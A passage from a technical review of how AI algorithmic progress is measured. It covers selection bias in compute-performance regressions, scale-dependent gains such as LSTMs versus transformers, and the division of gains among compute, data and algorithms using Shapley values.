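When $\lambda$ is positive, the selection effect lowers the estimate in two ways. It makes compute look more productive than it is, which raises the denominator. Because compute grew over the years, the overstated compute effect also accounts for more of the historical improvement and leaves less for time, which lowers the numerator.

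For a worked example, let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both be 0.15, close to the coefficients that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for vision, and let $\rho$ be 1.4, which is roughly fourfold growth in compute each year:

| $\lambda$ | Estimated compute effect | Estimated time effect | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.108 | 13.9 months |
| 0 (no selection) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8.3 months |
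| −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.192 | 5.2 months |

The true doubling time is 8.3 months in every row. The error in the growth rate is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}\left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}+\rho\right)$$

The bracketed term is the total growth rate of effective compute, so the same selection lowers the estimated rate more in a field where compute is growing quickly. With $\lambda$ at 0.03, the estimated rate would fall from 1 to 0.83 if compute didn't grow, and to 0.6 if it grew fourfold.

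Selection of this size is plausible. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and date, models from major developers at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more compute-efficient than those at the 10th. In their full data set, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If efficiency and compute are both roughly log-normal, a correlation of only 0.3 between their logarithms would make $\lambda$ a fifth of $\beta$, as in the table. Some of the 41-fold spread must come from noise in the compute estimates and test scores, so the correlation needed may be higher.

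### Whitfill's simulation and the factor of nine

Whitfill derives the bias for training data rather than compute, but the algebra is the same. He proves that the error and the correlation between algorithm quality and data set size have opposite signs. The proof assumes that data sets have grown, that more data helps, that algorithms have improved, and that any negative correlation is too weak to make the estimated benefit of data zero or negative.

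He thinks the regression could be biased in either direction. Companies with strong data engineering may have both the largest data sets and the best algorithms, in which case the regression understates progress. But a company whose algorithms let it lead the market with a modest data set has little reason to build a larger one. If that behaviour is common, the regression overstates progress.

Whitfill's simulation shows both errors. He took the actual data set sizes and dates from the language study, set the true data exponent to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 0.45 a year in logarithms, and added random differences in algorithm quality. He then ran 1,000 simulations at each of a range of correlations. The true rate implies a doubling time of 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated a rate of 0.165, or a doubling time of 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5,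 it estimated 0.93, or 9 months. Whitfill cautions that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed algorithms differ.

Later papers have mostly cited the note as a reason to lower estimates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues write that correcting the bias may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, but they do not mention that the correction could also raise the estimate. Epoch AI mentions both possibilities, but the only figure it gives is that progress might be up to nine times slower.

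That figure comes from a separate rough calculation. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while the regression in the language study gave about 0.04. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 in the denominator makes estimated progress about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, because the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic yearly growth rate, so it reduces the total gain by much more than an order of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. At one-ninth of that rate, the gain over the same period would be about threefold.

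The bias formula gives a reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Lowering the data coefficient from 0.37 to 0.04 would require a $\lambda$ of −0.33. The same selection would have inflated the time coefficient by 0.33 times the yearly growth of log data. But the estimated time coefficient for data is only 0.038, so the true coefficient could be positive only if training sets grew by less than about 12% a year, or under threefold in nine years. They grew much faster. Many early models in the sample learned only from the benchmark's own training text, while GPT-3, from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens. In this simplified setting with data as the only input, selection could therefore explain the entire gap only if algorithms had become worse at using data. Other differences, such as the range of model sizes in the sample, probably account for much of the gap.

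There is weak evidence that the bias overstates progress. The within-family estimate of the return to compute in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which avoids this kind of selection, was 0.168, higher than the roughly 0.12 from pooling all models with a time trend. If the within-family estimate is right, $\lambda$ is about −0.05, and the pooled estimate of progress is too high. However, the estimate from the Llama 3.1 family alone was also 0.12. Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to use compute less efficiently, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

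### The same problem in the economics of firms

Economists identified this problem long before anyone applied production functions to AI. Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, pointed out that firms choose their inputs in the light of their own productivity, which the economist can't observe. Suppose output is $Y = AL^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is labour, and every firm pays the same wage $w$ and sells at the same price $p$. A firm that maximises profit hires workers until the last one adds just enough revenue to cover the wage, so $\alpha pY/L = w$. Taking logarithms gives

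$$\ln Y = \ln L + \ln\frac{w}{\alpha p}$$

Firms with a higher $A$ hire more workers, and output rises exactly in proportion to labour. A regression of log output on log labour therefore returns a coefficient of 1, whatever the true value of $\alpha$.

AI developers could produce an equally extreme error in the other direction. Suppose all the developers in a given year want to match the same rival, and each buys only the compute it needs to do so. Their models would perform equally well despite using different amounts of compute. The regression would estimate that compute has no effect and that the rate of progress is infinite. In the notation above, this happens when $\lambda = -\beta$.

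Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, used investment to infer productivity. They assumed that, among firms of the same age with the same capital, more productive firms invest more. A flexible function of investment, capital and age can then stand in for productivity in the regression, which removes the bias from the labour coefficient. They could estimate the effect of capital because a firm's current capital reflects earlier decisions, so it can't respond to a new, unexpected change in productivity.

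Applying this method to AI would require repeated observations of each developer, including the compute behind each model. It would also require a type of spending, such as investment in chips, that rises with algorithm quality and does not depend on anything else the analyst can't see. Chip spending is a doubtful candidate because it also depends on supply and access to finance. The analyst would also need to know how much compute each developer had committed before it learned how well its latest algorithms worked. Public data sets rarely contain this information.

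Olley and Pakes also corrected for firms that close. A firm with a lot of capital may stay open despite low productivity, while a small firm survives only if it is productive. Publication could have a similar effect in AI, because a model trained with little compute attracts attention mainly when it is unusually efficient, whereas a very large one attracts attention anyway. Compute and algorithm quality would then be negatively correlated among the models that reach a data set, which would exaggerate progress. Selecting models by their results can add to the effect. When a paper presented ten or more models, Ho and colleagues prioritized those with the lowest perplexity in their category, and Erdil and Besiroglu took only the top models from each paper.

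It is also hard to tell which input new algorithms save. In *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed that one economy's history of output, inputs and prices can't reveal both how easily one input replaces another and which input technical change favours, unless the economist restricts how technology may change.

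For AI, take a production function in which algorithms multiply compute by $A_C$ and data by $A_D$:

$$Y = \left[(A_C C)^r + (A_D D)^r\right]^{1/r}$$

A higher $r$ means that compute and data replace each other more easily. The benefit of a little more compute, relative to a little more data, is

$$\left(\frac{A_C}{A_D}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{C}{D}\right)^{r-1}$$

Suppose the amount of compute per unit of data rises tenfold over a decade and this relative benefit stays the same. Whether algorithms improved the use of compute or the use of data more then depends on $r$. If $r$ is 0.5, they must have improved the use of compute ten times as much as the use of data. If $r$ is −1, they must have improved the use of data 100 times as much as the use of compute.

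To separate the two, researchers would need models trained at the same date, with the same algorithms, but at very different ratios of compute to data. They could estimate $r$ from these models, then compare models from different dates to find which efficiency had improved. Existing data contain little of this variation. For example, more than half the image classifiers in the vision study were trained on the same set of images. The vision and language regressions instead assume a fixed form for the equation and a constant rate of improvement, which is another reason to distrust their split between kinds of efficiency.

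### What else the trend absorbs

Even without selection, the time trend is a residual, so it also reflects unmeasured improvements such as better training data. The regressions measure the number of tokens but not their quality, so they attribute the gain from replacing a poor data set with a cleaner one of the same size to time. For this reason, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge (2025) calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever remains after accounting for compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found larger gains from newer data than from newer model recipes in small-scale experiments. Data quality can also cause selection bias if developers with more money buy both better data and more compute.

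Changes in testing can have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered the perplexity of one older network by about 30%, or more than three years of progress at that rate. Reversing some formatting quirks in one of the Wikipedia test sets lowered perplexity by about 10%. Training data can also happen to suit the test. In a reconstruction of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text without changing the total amount of data cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59.

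Ho and colleagues reply that changes in evaluation are unlikely to produce a 10% improvement every year. This is a good argument that such changes don't explain the whole trend, but a single large change partway through the period could still steepen it. Their estimate hardly moved, however, when they added a term for vocabulary size. They also roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context windows, which let a model use more of the preceding text, may have been 10% to 60% as large as the whole measured effect of algorithms. Whether longer context counts as a better algorithm or an easier test is partly a matter of definition.

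Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes compute harder to account for. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the small model's compute would show a roughly 33-fold gain in efficiency, although the small model could not have existed without the teacher's training run. The language study excluded models known to use distillation, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did the same in its main estimate. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so exclusion can't be complete. In the latter study, however, including distilled models lowered the central estimate from about 6-fold to 5-fold a year.

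### What developer effects can and cannot correct

Developer coefficients like those Mertens and colleagues use absorb any lasting advantage a company has over its rivals, which removes one form of selection. The regression then estimates the effect of compute by comparing models from the same company, after adjusting for their dates.

The correction fails when algorithm quality varies within a company. If a company reserves its largest training run for its best recipe, the regression would understate progress. A company may also tune small models more thoroughly because each attempt takes less compute, and the regression would then overstate progress. Mertens and colleagues suggest that repeated experimentation is easier at small scale. They also note that they had too few models per company to let developer effects change over time, so any change in a company's relative quality goes into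 the residual, where it can still be correlated with compute.

The regression has a separate coefficient for each of the ten major developers. It places the other developers, which produced most of the models, in three groups according to the average compute of their models. Developers in the same group share a coefficient, even though their algorithms can differ greatly.

Distillation, better data and easier tests also remain in the period effects if they spread across the industry.

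### Why accurate predictions do not rule out bias

Ho and colleagues defend their choice of equation with cross-validation, which tests it on models left out of the fit. This guards against fitting noise, but it can't detect selection. If developers with better algorithms use more compute, high compute is a sign of better algorithms as well as a cause of better performance. An equation whose compute coefficient includes both effects will predict the performance of new models more accurately than one with the true coefficient. In the worked example above, with $\lambda$ at 0.03, cross-validation would favour 0.18 over the correct 0.15.

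Inspecting the residuals doesn't help either, because ordinary least squares makes them uncorrelated with compute in the sample, whether or not true algorithm quality is correlated with compute.

Agreement among specifications has the same weakness. The many equations in the language study use the same models, so any correlation between compute and algorithm quality in those models affects every equation. Changing the exponents or adding a term for vocabulary can't remove that correlation.

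Agreement between studies is better evidence because they use different data. Several approaches find that efficiency improves several-fold a year, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also cites OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b, which did much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge with the same training compute. That comparison shows real progress without relying on a regression. But to convert the gain into an annual rate of 2-fold to 5-fold, Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and scores among earlier GPT models, which also improved in other ways as their compute grew.

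*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines three estimates that imply similar halving times, about six to eight months, but may measure different things. The first is the regression estimate for training compute. The second, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may include software that makes better use of particular chips. The third is for the cost of running a finished model, which can fall because small models learn from ever better large ones. The similarity of the three estimates therefore does little to confirm the regression.

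Whitfill proposes two remedies that would address selection directly. Researchers could assign compute or algorithms at random in an experiment, so that neither depends on the other. Or they could find an instrument, meaning an event that changes how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their algorithms. If $z$ is such an event and the analyst has removed the time trend from all the variables, the true effect of compute is

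$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,z)}{\operatorname{Cov}(c,z)}$$

An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might help separate the effect of time from the effect of compute if it affected some developers and not others. A long shortage probably would not, since developers who expect little compute have a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

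## What the regression does when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale

Randomly assigned compute would remove selection bias, but the regressions would still rely on the assumption that a new algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. This assumption arises because the analyst converts the time trend to compute by dividing the time effect, $\gamma$, by the effect of log compute, $k$, and neither depends on how much compute a model used. Under this assumption, if newer algorithms save 99% of the compute in the largest training run, they also save 99% in a run on a laptop. Ho and colleagues and Mertens and colleagues both make this assumption in their main equations.

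On a graph of performance against log compute, this kind of progress moves the curve to the left without changing its shape. Epoch AI contrasts it with progress that makes the curve steeper, so that larger training runs save proportionally more, and notes that statistical estimates tend to assume this second kind doesn't occur. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, although their trend implies more than twice that over nine years. They also warn that recent innovations may do little for very small models.

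### Two power laws with different exponents

Suppose that the removable part of the loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ under an old algorithm and $bC^{-\beta}$ under a new one. To match a new model trained with compute $C$, the old algorithm needs an amount $C_{\text{old}}$ such that

$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha} = b\,C^{-\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_{\text{old}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha}$$

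Dividing by $C$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ disappears and the gain is constant, as the standard regression assumes. If $\beta/\alpha$ is 1.2, each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by $10^{0.2}$, or 1.58. An algorithm that gives a twofold gain at $10^{18}$ operations then gives a 50-fold gain at $10^{25}$.

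The gain can also shrink with scale, when $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper that found this pattern in data filtering, which improved models trained with little compute but helped less as compute grew, until using all the data was better.

Suppose that every developer adopts the new algorithm and nobody invents another. Compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. With $\beta/\alpha$ at 1.2, the gain over the old algorithm rises by a factor of $4.1^{0.2}$, or about 1.33, every year, and by a factor of 17 over ten years. Anyone who measures progress against the old algorithm will see steady gains, even though the algorithms have not changed.

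Whether a regression shows this false trend depends on its compute coefficient. Let performance be the negative logarithm of the removable loss, and let log compute grow by $\rho$ a year. After the switch, performance rises by $\beta\rho$ a year, all of it due to compute. A regression with compute coefficient $k$ attributes only $k\rho$ to compute and leaves $(\beta-k)\rho$ to time. Dividing by $k$ gives the apparent growth rate of effective compute:

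$$\left(\frac{\beta}{k}-1\right)\rho$$

If $k$ equals the old exponent $\alpha$, the regression shows the full 1.33-fold yearly gain. If $k$ equals the new exponent $\beta$, it correctly shows no gain, and if $k$ is halfway between the two, it shows a 1.14-fold gain. A regression that pools models built with both algorithms will usually produce an intermediate $k$, so the estimated rate of progress depends on how many models of each kind the analyst happened to collect.

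### Scaling experiments with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and updates a stored memory after each one. It was the leading design for language models before the transformer, which processes all the tokens in a passage at once.

They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same collection of web text, using 40 training tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each design. One of the transformers was modern. Another, the "historical" transformer, reversed four improvements made since 2017. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level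 of compute:

| Design | Coefficient | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Historical transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The ratio of the modern transformer's exponent to the LSTM's is about 1.39, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by 2.4. The ratio between the two transformers' exponents is only about 1.04, so the later improvements saved nearly the same proportion of compute at every scale in the experiment.

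The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. The larger figure depends on some extrapolation, because a 29-fold gap on the fitted curves corresponds to an LSTM trained with about $10^{18}$ operations, while the largest LSTM in the experiment used about $10^{17}$ by the usual $6ND$ approximation.

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues considered is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute $C$ into larger models, with model size $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data $D$ as $C^{0.27}$. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 implied that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wasted by assuming that the Chinchilla law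 was correct, rather than by training models. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6-fold at $10^{16}$ operations, almost none at $10^{19}$, and 7-fold at $10^{23}$. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 2-fold to 4-fold for the same change at the scale of the largest language models. Because the gain falls before it rises, no pair of simple power laws can describe it.

Extending these results to the compute used by notable models in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a log scale, or a factor of about 1,270. The remaining factor of less than 3 comes from later improvements to the transformer and an assumed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

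The constant-gain assumption leads to a very different estimate for the transformer. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer reduces the removable loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. Because they used the same exponents across architectures, the compute-equivalent gain changed little with scale, from 6.6-fold at $10^{22}$ operations to 7.2-fold at $10^{25}$. In contrast, the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give the historical transformer a roughly thousandfold advantage over the LSTM at $10^{22}$.

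### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The thousandfold figure depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, and fewer for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with up to $10^{23}$. The difference between the exponents could change with scale. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

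Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the exponents by making the gap 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the loss at $10^{16}$ operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the coefficient of the power law unchanged, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second test is harsher than necessary, because it also changes the predicted losses within the range they measured, but even the first leaves nearly two orders of magnitude of uncertainty. The statistical errors of the exponents are far smaller, at most 0.001, but they don't include the risk that a power law fitted to tiny models fails at larger sizes. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a total of 6,930-fold, which revision has since halved.

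The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues took most of its settings from a well-tuned 2017 recipe but removed dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test at one size. However, they kept the LSTM at one layer and only made it wider, while the transformers grew in both width and depth. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at the sizes they tried, but a deeper network might do better at a larger size, in which case the one-layer curve would exaggerate the transformer's advantage. They also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. On the other hand, every training sequence was only 128 tokens long, which may have favoured the LSTM because transformers probably benefit more from long passages.

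The earlier studies that Gundlach and colleagues review do not settle whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers also had a steeper exponent than LSTMs on speech data. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues compared translation models, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid, and found little difference in how loss fell with more data.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classifies the transformer as an innovation that helps mainly at large scale. It estimates the gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, using the translation results in the original transformer paper. The lower end comes from a transformer trained with $3.3\times10^{18}$ operations that did at least as well as a rival model trained with $7.7\times10^{19}$. The upper end comes from a larger transformer, trained with $2.3\times10^{19}$ operations, that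 performed about as well as a rival trained with $1.2\times10^{21}$. The saving is greater in the larger comparison, as expected if the benefit depends on scale, but the larger rival was also an ensemble of several networks, which uses a lot of compute to improve a score.

In their own experiments, Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes. Innovations they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they expected to need more compute made the smaller models worse and roughly broke even in the larger ones. This improvement with size supports their classification, but breaking even at the largest size tested is weak evidence that these innovations would give large gains in bigger models.

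### The rate depends on the reference algorithm

If an algorithm's gains vary with scale, the same series of models can show different rates of algorithmic progress depending on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but are trained with more compute each year. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 relative to transformers without mixture-of-experts.

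Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% figure measures how quickly the LSTM is falling behind. It isn't evidence that next year's models will use compute more efficiently than this year's, because the method is the same throughout. A regression has no explicit reference algorithm, but its compute coefficient has an effect similar to choosing one. A coefficient close to the LSTM's exponent would produce a trend like the 63% rate, while one close to the transformer's would produce almost no trend.

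The exact 0% depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a 2-fold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two later papers that found a larger gain, which grew with compute. One estimated it at 7-fold at $10^{22}$ operations and the other at 20-fold at $10^{20}$. If either is right, the series would show some growth against ordinary transformers too. The example would then need to change, but the argument would still hold for any innovation whose gain is constant.

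Forethought also uses figures from the first version of the paper to separate the effect of new algorithms from that of growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over the LSTM reached 21,400-fold at the compute that notable models used, a doubling time of about 7 months. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations, the gain would have reached only 155-fold, a doubling time of about 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch to transformers, so a doubling time describes it poorly. The remaining factor of 138 is an interaction, because it required both the new algorithms and the extra compute.

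### Letting the effect of compute change

An analyst can drop the constant-gain assumption by adding the product of compute and date to the regression. With $c$ for log compute, the equation becomes

$$y = kc + \gamma t + \delta ct$$

Holding performance fixed while the date changes gives

$$(k+\delta t)\,dc + (\gamma+\delta c)\,dt = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\gamma+\delta c}{k+\delta t}$$

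When $\delta$ is zero, this is the familiar $\gamma/k$. When $\delta$ is positive, progress is faster for larger models. Suppose $k$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.15, $\delta$ is 0.01, and $c$ is zero for a reference training run at date zero. The compute needed for a given performance then falls 2.7-fold a year at the reference scale, 4.3-fold for a run with 1,000 times as much compute, and 1.7-fold for a run with a thousandth as much. Anyone publishing a rate would therefore have to state the scale to which it applies. The coefficient $\gamma$ alone is the time effect where $c$ is zero, which means a training run of a single operation if $c$ is the raw logarithm of compute.

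Data that can reveal $\delta$ is hard to find. The most informative models would pair old algorithms with huge amounts of compute, or new algorithms with very little, but developers have no reason to train an LSTM at the scale of a modern frontier model. Because compute has grown steadily, the product $ct$ also closely resembles $t^2$. The regression therefore cannot easily distinguish gains that grow with scale from an acceleration in algorithmic progress at every scale.

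Alternatively, the scaling exponents themselves can vary. Ho and colleagues tried three such equations alongside their preferred one, model 7. Lower cross-validation errors are better, and each figure is the best result across the six penalty strengths:

| Equation | What changes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | Constant yearly gain | 0.04856 |
| Model 13 | Constant yearly gain, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.05005 |
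| Model 14 | Exponents change over time, with no other progress | 0.06302 |
| Model 15 | Constant yearly gain, and exponents change over time | 0.04862 |
| Model 16 | No algorithmic progress | 0.06310 |

Models 7 and 15 are indistinguishable in cross-validation, and model 13 is only about 3% worse. Model 14 predicts barely better than an equation with no progress. Ho and colleagues conclude that changes in the exponents made a negligible contribution. The rates of change they estimated were tiny, generally around 0.001 to 0.01.

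The design of these equations weakens that conclusion. As written, models 14 and 15 make the exponents depend on the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. If the code follows the formula, a rate of 0.01 would change an exponent by about 0.00005 over that period. Raising the data exponent by 20% from about 0.03 would need a rate above 1, which the penalty on large coefficients would discourage. Model 13 gives transformers their own exponents but no constant of their own, which forces transformers and other networks of the same date to perform equally at one reference size and amount of data. The results show that a constant gain fits the available models well, but they are poor evidence that gains don't depend on scale.

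### Evidence from recent models

In the split sample in Mertens and colleagues, the implied gains are 1.7-fold for smaller models and 51-fold for larger ones. Much of this gap comes from the compute coefficient, which weakens the evidence that progress has helped large models more. If the larger models had the smaller models' coefficient, their period effect would imply a 5.4-fold gain instead of a 51-fold one. The two halves also differ most clearly in this coefficient. If the halves are treated as independent, their compute coefficients differ by about 2.4 standard errors and their period effects by only one.

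A lower compute coefficient among larger models means that, within this group, extra compute came with a smaller improvement in scores, so any given improvement is equivalent to more compute. It does not mean that newer algorithms scale better. Possible causes include a real flattening of the relationship between compute and scores, and errors in outside estimates of the compute used for large proprietary models, which could make the relationship look flatter than it is.

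The factors are very uncertain. With the compute coefficient held fixed, the 95% interval runs from a 4-fold loss of efficiency to a 12-fold gain for smaller models, and from about a 4-fold to a 700-fold gain for larger models. The intervals overlap, so the data are compatible with the same gain in both halves.

Mertens and colleagues also tested for scale dependence more directly, by letting the compute coefficient differ between periods in the full sample of 809 models. The coefficient was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second and 0.160 higher in the third, but neither increase was statistically significant.

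The test was too imprecise to rule out a large increase in the coefficient. The point estimates put the last coefficient 25% above the first, a bigger change than the ratio of 1.2 in the example above. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about −0.22 to 0.54, which easily includes the rise of about 0.25 needed to match the ratio between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents. Finding no increase would also be compatible with the scaling experiments, because almost all the models released between 2022 and 2025 were already transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found little difference between the exponents of older and newer transformers.

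*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers the same possibility for its capability index. Its main estimate assumes that progress raises capability by the same amount at every compute budget. If algorithms instead increased $k$, the return to compute, the yearly gain in capability would be greater at larger budgets. As a check on the main results, the study grouped models with similar training compute and measured how quickly the best capability in each group rose. The rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with no consistent relationship to compute:

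| Training compute (operations) | Models | Capability gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| about $10^{23}$ | 7 | 1.6 |
| about $10^{24}$ | 4 | 0.3 |
| about $10^{25}$ | 6 | 0.8 |
| about $3\times10^{25}$ | 9 | 0.2 |
| about $4\times10^{26}$ | 3 | 1.2 |

Each group has so few models that the differences could easily be noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves the question open because a proper test would need models that were at the frontier when released but used very different amounts of compute. Developers have rarely produced such models around the same time, since the frontier at any date consists mostly of their largest training runs.

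## Dividing a gain among compute, data and algorithms with Shapley values

A regression gives a rate of progress across many systems, whereas the Shapley value divides one particular gain among the factors that produced it. The division needs a rule because the factors work together. Suppose that giving an old method modern compute adds 10 points to its score on some test, that running a modern method on the old amount of compute adds 4 points, and that making both changes adds 30:

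| Gain in points | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 0 | 10 |
| New algorithm | 4 | 30 |

Changing only the algorithm adds 4 points, changing only compute adds 10, and changing both adds 30. An analyst who changes the algorithm first therefore credits it with 4 points, or 13% of the gain, while one who changes compute first credits the algorithm with the remaining 20 points, or 67%. The results differ because 16 of the points (30 − 10 − 4), called the interaction, appear only when both factors change, and the analyst credits all of them to whichever factor changes last. The Shapley value averages each factor's credit over the two orders, which gives the algorithm 12 points, or 40%, and compute 18 points, or 60%.

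### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1951 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Here the members are the factors, and $v(S)$ is the gain when only the factors in the set $S$ take their new values. With $n$ factors in the full set $N$, the value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

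The bracketed term is the amount factor $i$ adds once the factors in $S$ have changed. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. Compute, data and algorithms can change in six orders. Algorithms come first in two, last in two, after compute alone in one and after data alone in one, so the four possible contributions of algorithms have weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

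Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four properties that together single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every combination of the others receive the same value.
- Null player: a factor that never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity (which they call linearity): if the gain is the sum of two separate gains, a factor's value is the sum of its values in each.

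Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. He listed only three himself, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency already excluded members who contribute nothing.

### Whether the equal split is a finding

The 16-point interaction follows from the four scores in the example, and the Shapley axioms require splitting it equally. Under the null-player axiom, compute gets the 10 points it adds alone and the algorithm gets its 4. Each factor adds none of the remaining 16 points alone and all of them when it comes last, so symmetry and efficiency require giving 8 to each. Additivity allows the analyst to add these shares together.

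A different rule could divide the interaction in proportion to what each factor achieves alone, which would give the algorithm 29% of the total instead of 40%. No measurement could show which share is right, because both rules are consistent with every score in the table. The argument for an equal split is that removing either factor eliminates the whole interaction, but this justifies equal shares only if both factors were equally open to change. If chips would have become cheaper whatever AI researchers did, it's reasonable to treat compute as the background and credit the algorithm with all 20 points it adds at modern scale.

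Counterfactual questions can be answered without a convention for dividing the interaction. Without the new algorithm, the score would have risen by 10 points instead of 30, so 67% of the gain would have disappeared. Without the new compute, 87% would have disappeared. These percentages add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. The 87% figure is the one that shows how much a limit on compute would have slowed progress, and the Shapley share of 60% would understate the effect.

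The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose that a new algorithm makes a program 4 times faster, new hardware makes it 10 times faster, and both together make it 40 times faster. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, and the algorithm's share is 38%. Now suppose the gain is measured in jobs per hour, and the program originally did one. The separate gains are 3 and 9 jobs per hour, and the joint gain is 39. The interaction is the remaining 27, more than two-thirds of the joint gain, and the algorithm's Shapley share is 42%.

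### Combinations that nobody ran

The example assumes all four scores are known, but for AI systems the scores for the intermediate combinations are usually predicted with a regression. With three factors, six of the eight combinations mix old and new, such as 2012 methods with 2022 compute and data. Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues, also use predictions for the two real systems, so their percentages divide the predicted gain, which can differ from the actual gain.

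These regressions also represent an algorithm only by its date. When Erdil and Besiroglu credit algorithms with 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, the figure reflects the time between the two networks and the field's average rate of progress, so a badly designed network with the same date, compute and data as ResNet-50 would receive the same division.

The Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of compute, data and algorithms, including hybrids that could not exist. AlexNet's training compute covered 90 passes over 1.28 million images, or about 115 million images in all. A network of the same size with the same compute could not complete one pass over a dataset of several hundred million images, like those used to train the largest vision models. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their equation may fail far outside the observed range, particularly where data greatly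 exceeds compute.

An error in the predicted score of one hybrid changes the shares. In the two-factor example, if the old algorithm with modern compute would really have gained 16 points instead of 10, the algorithm's share would fall from 40% to 30%. Scale-dependent innovations cause the opposite error. If older methods benefit less from extra compute than the regression assumes, as the experiments with LSTMs suggest, the predicted score for an old method at modern scale is too high, so the algorithm's share is too low.

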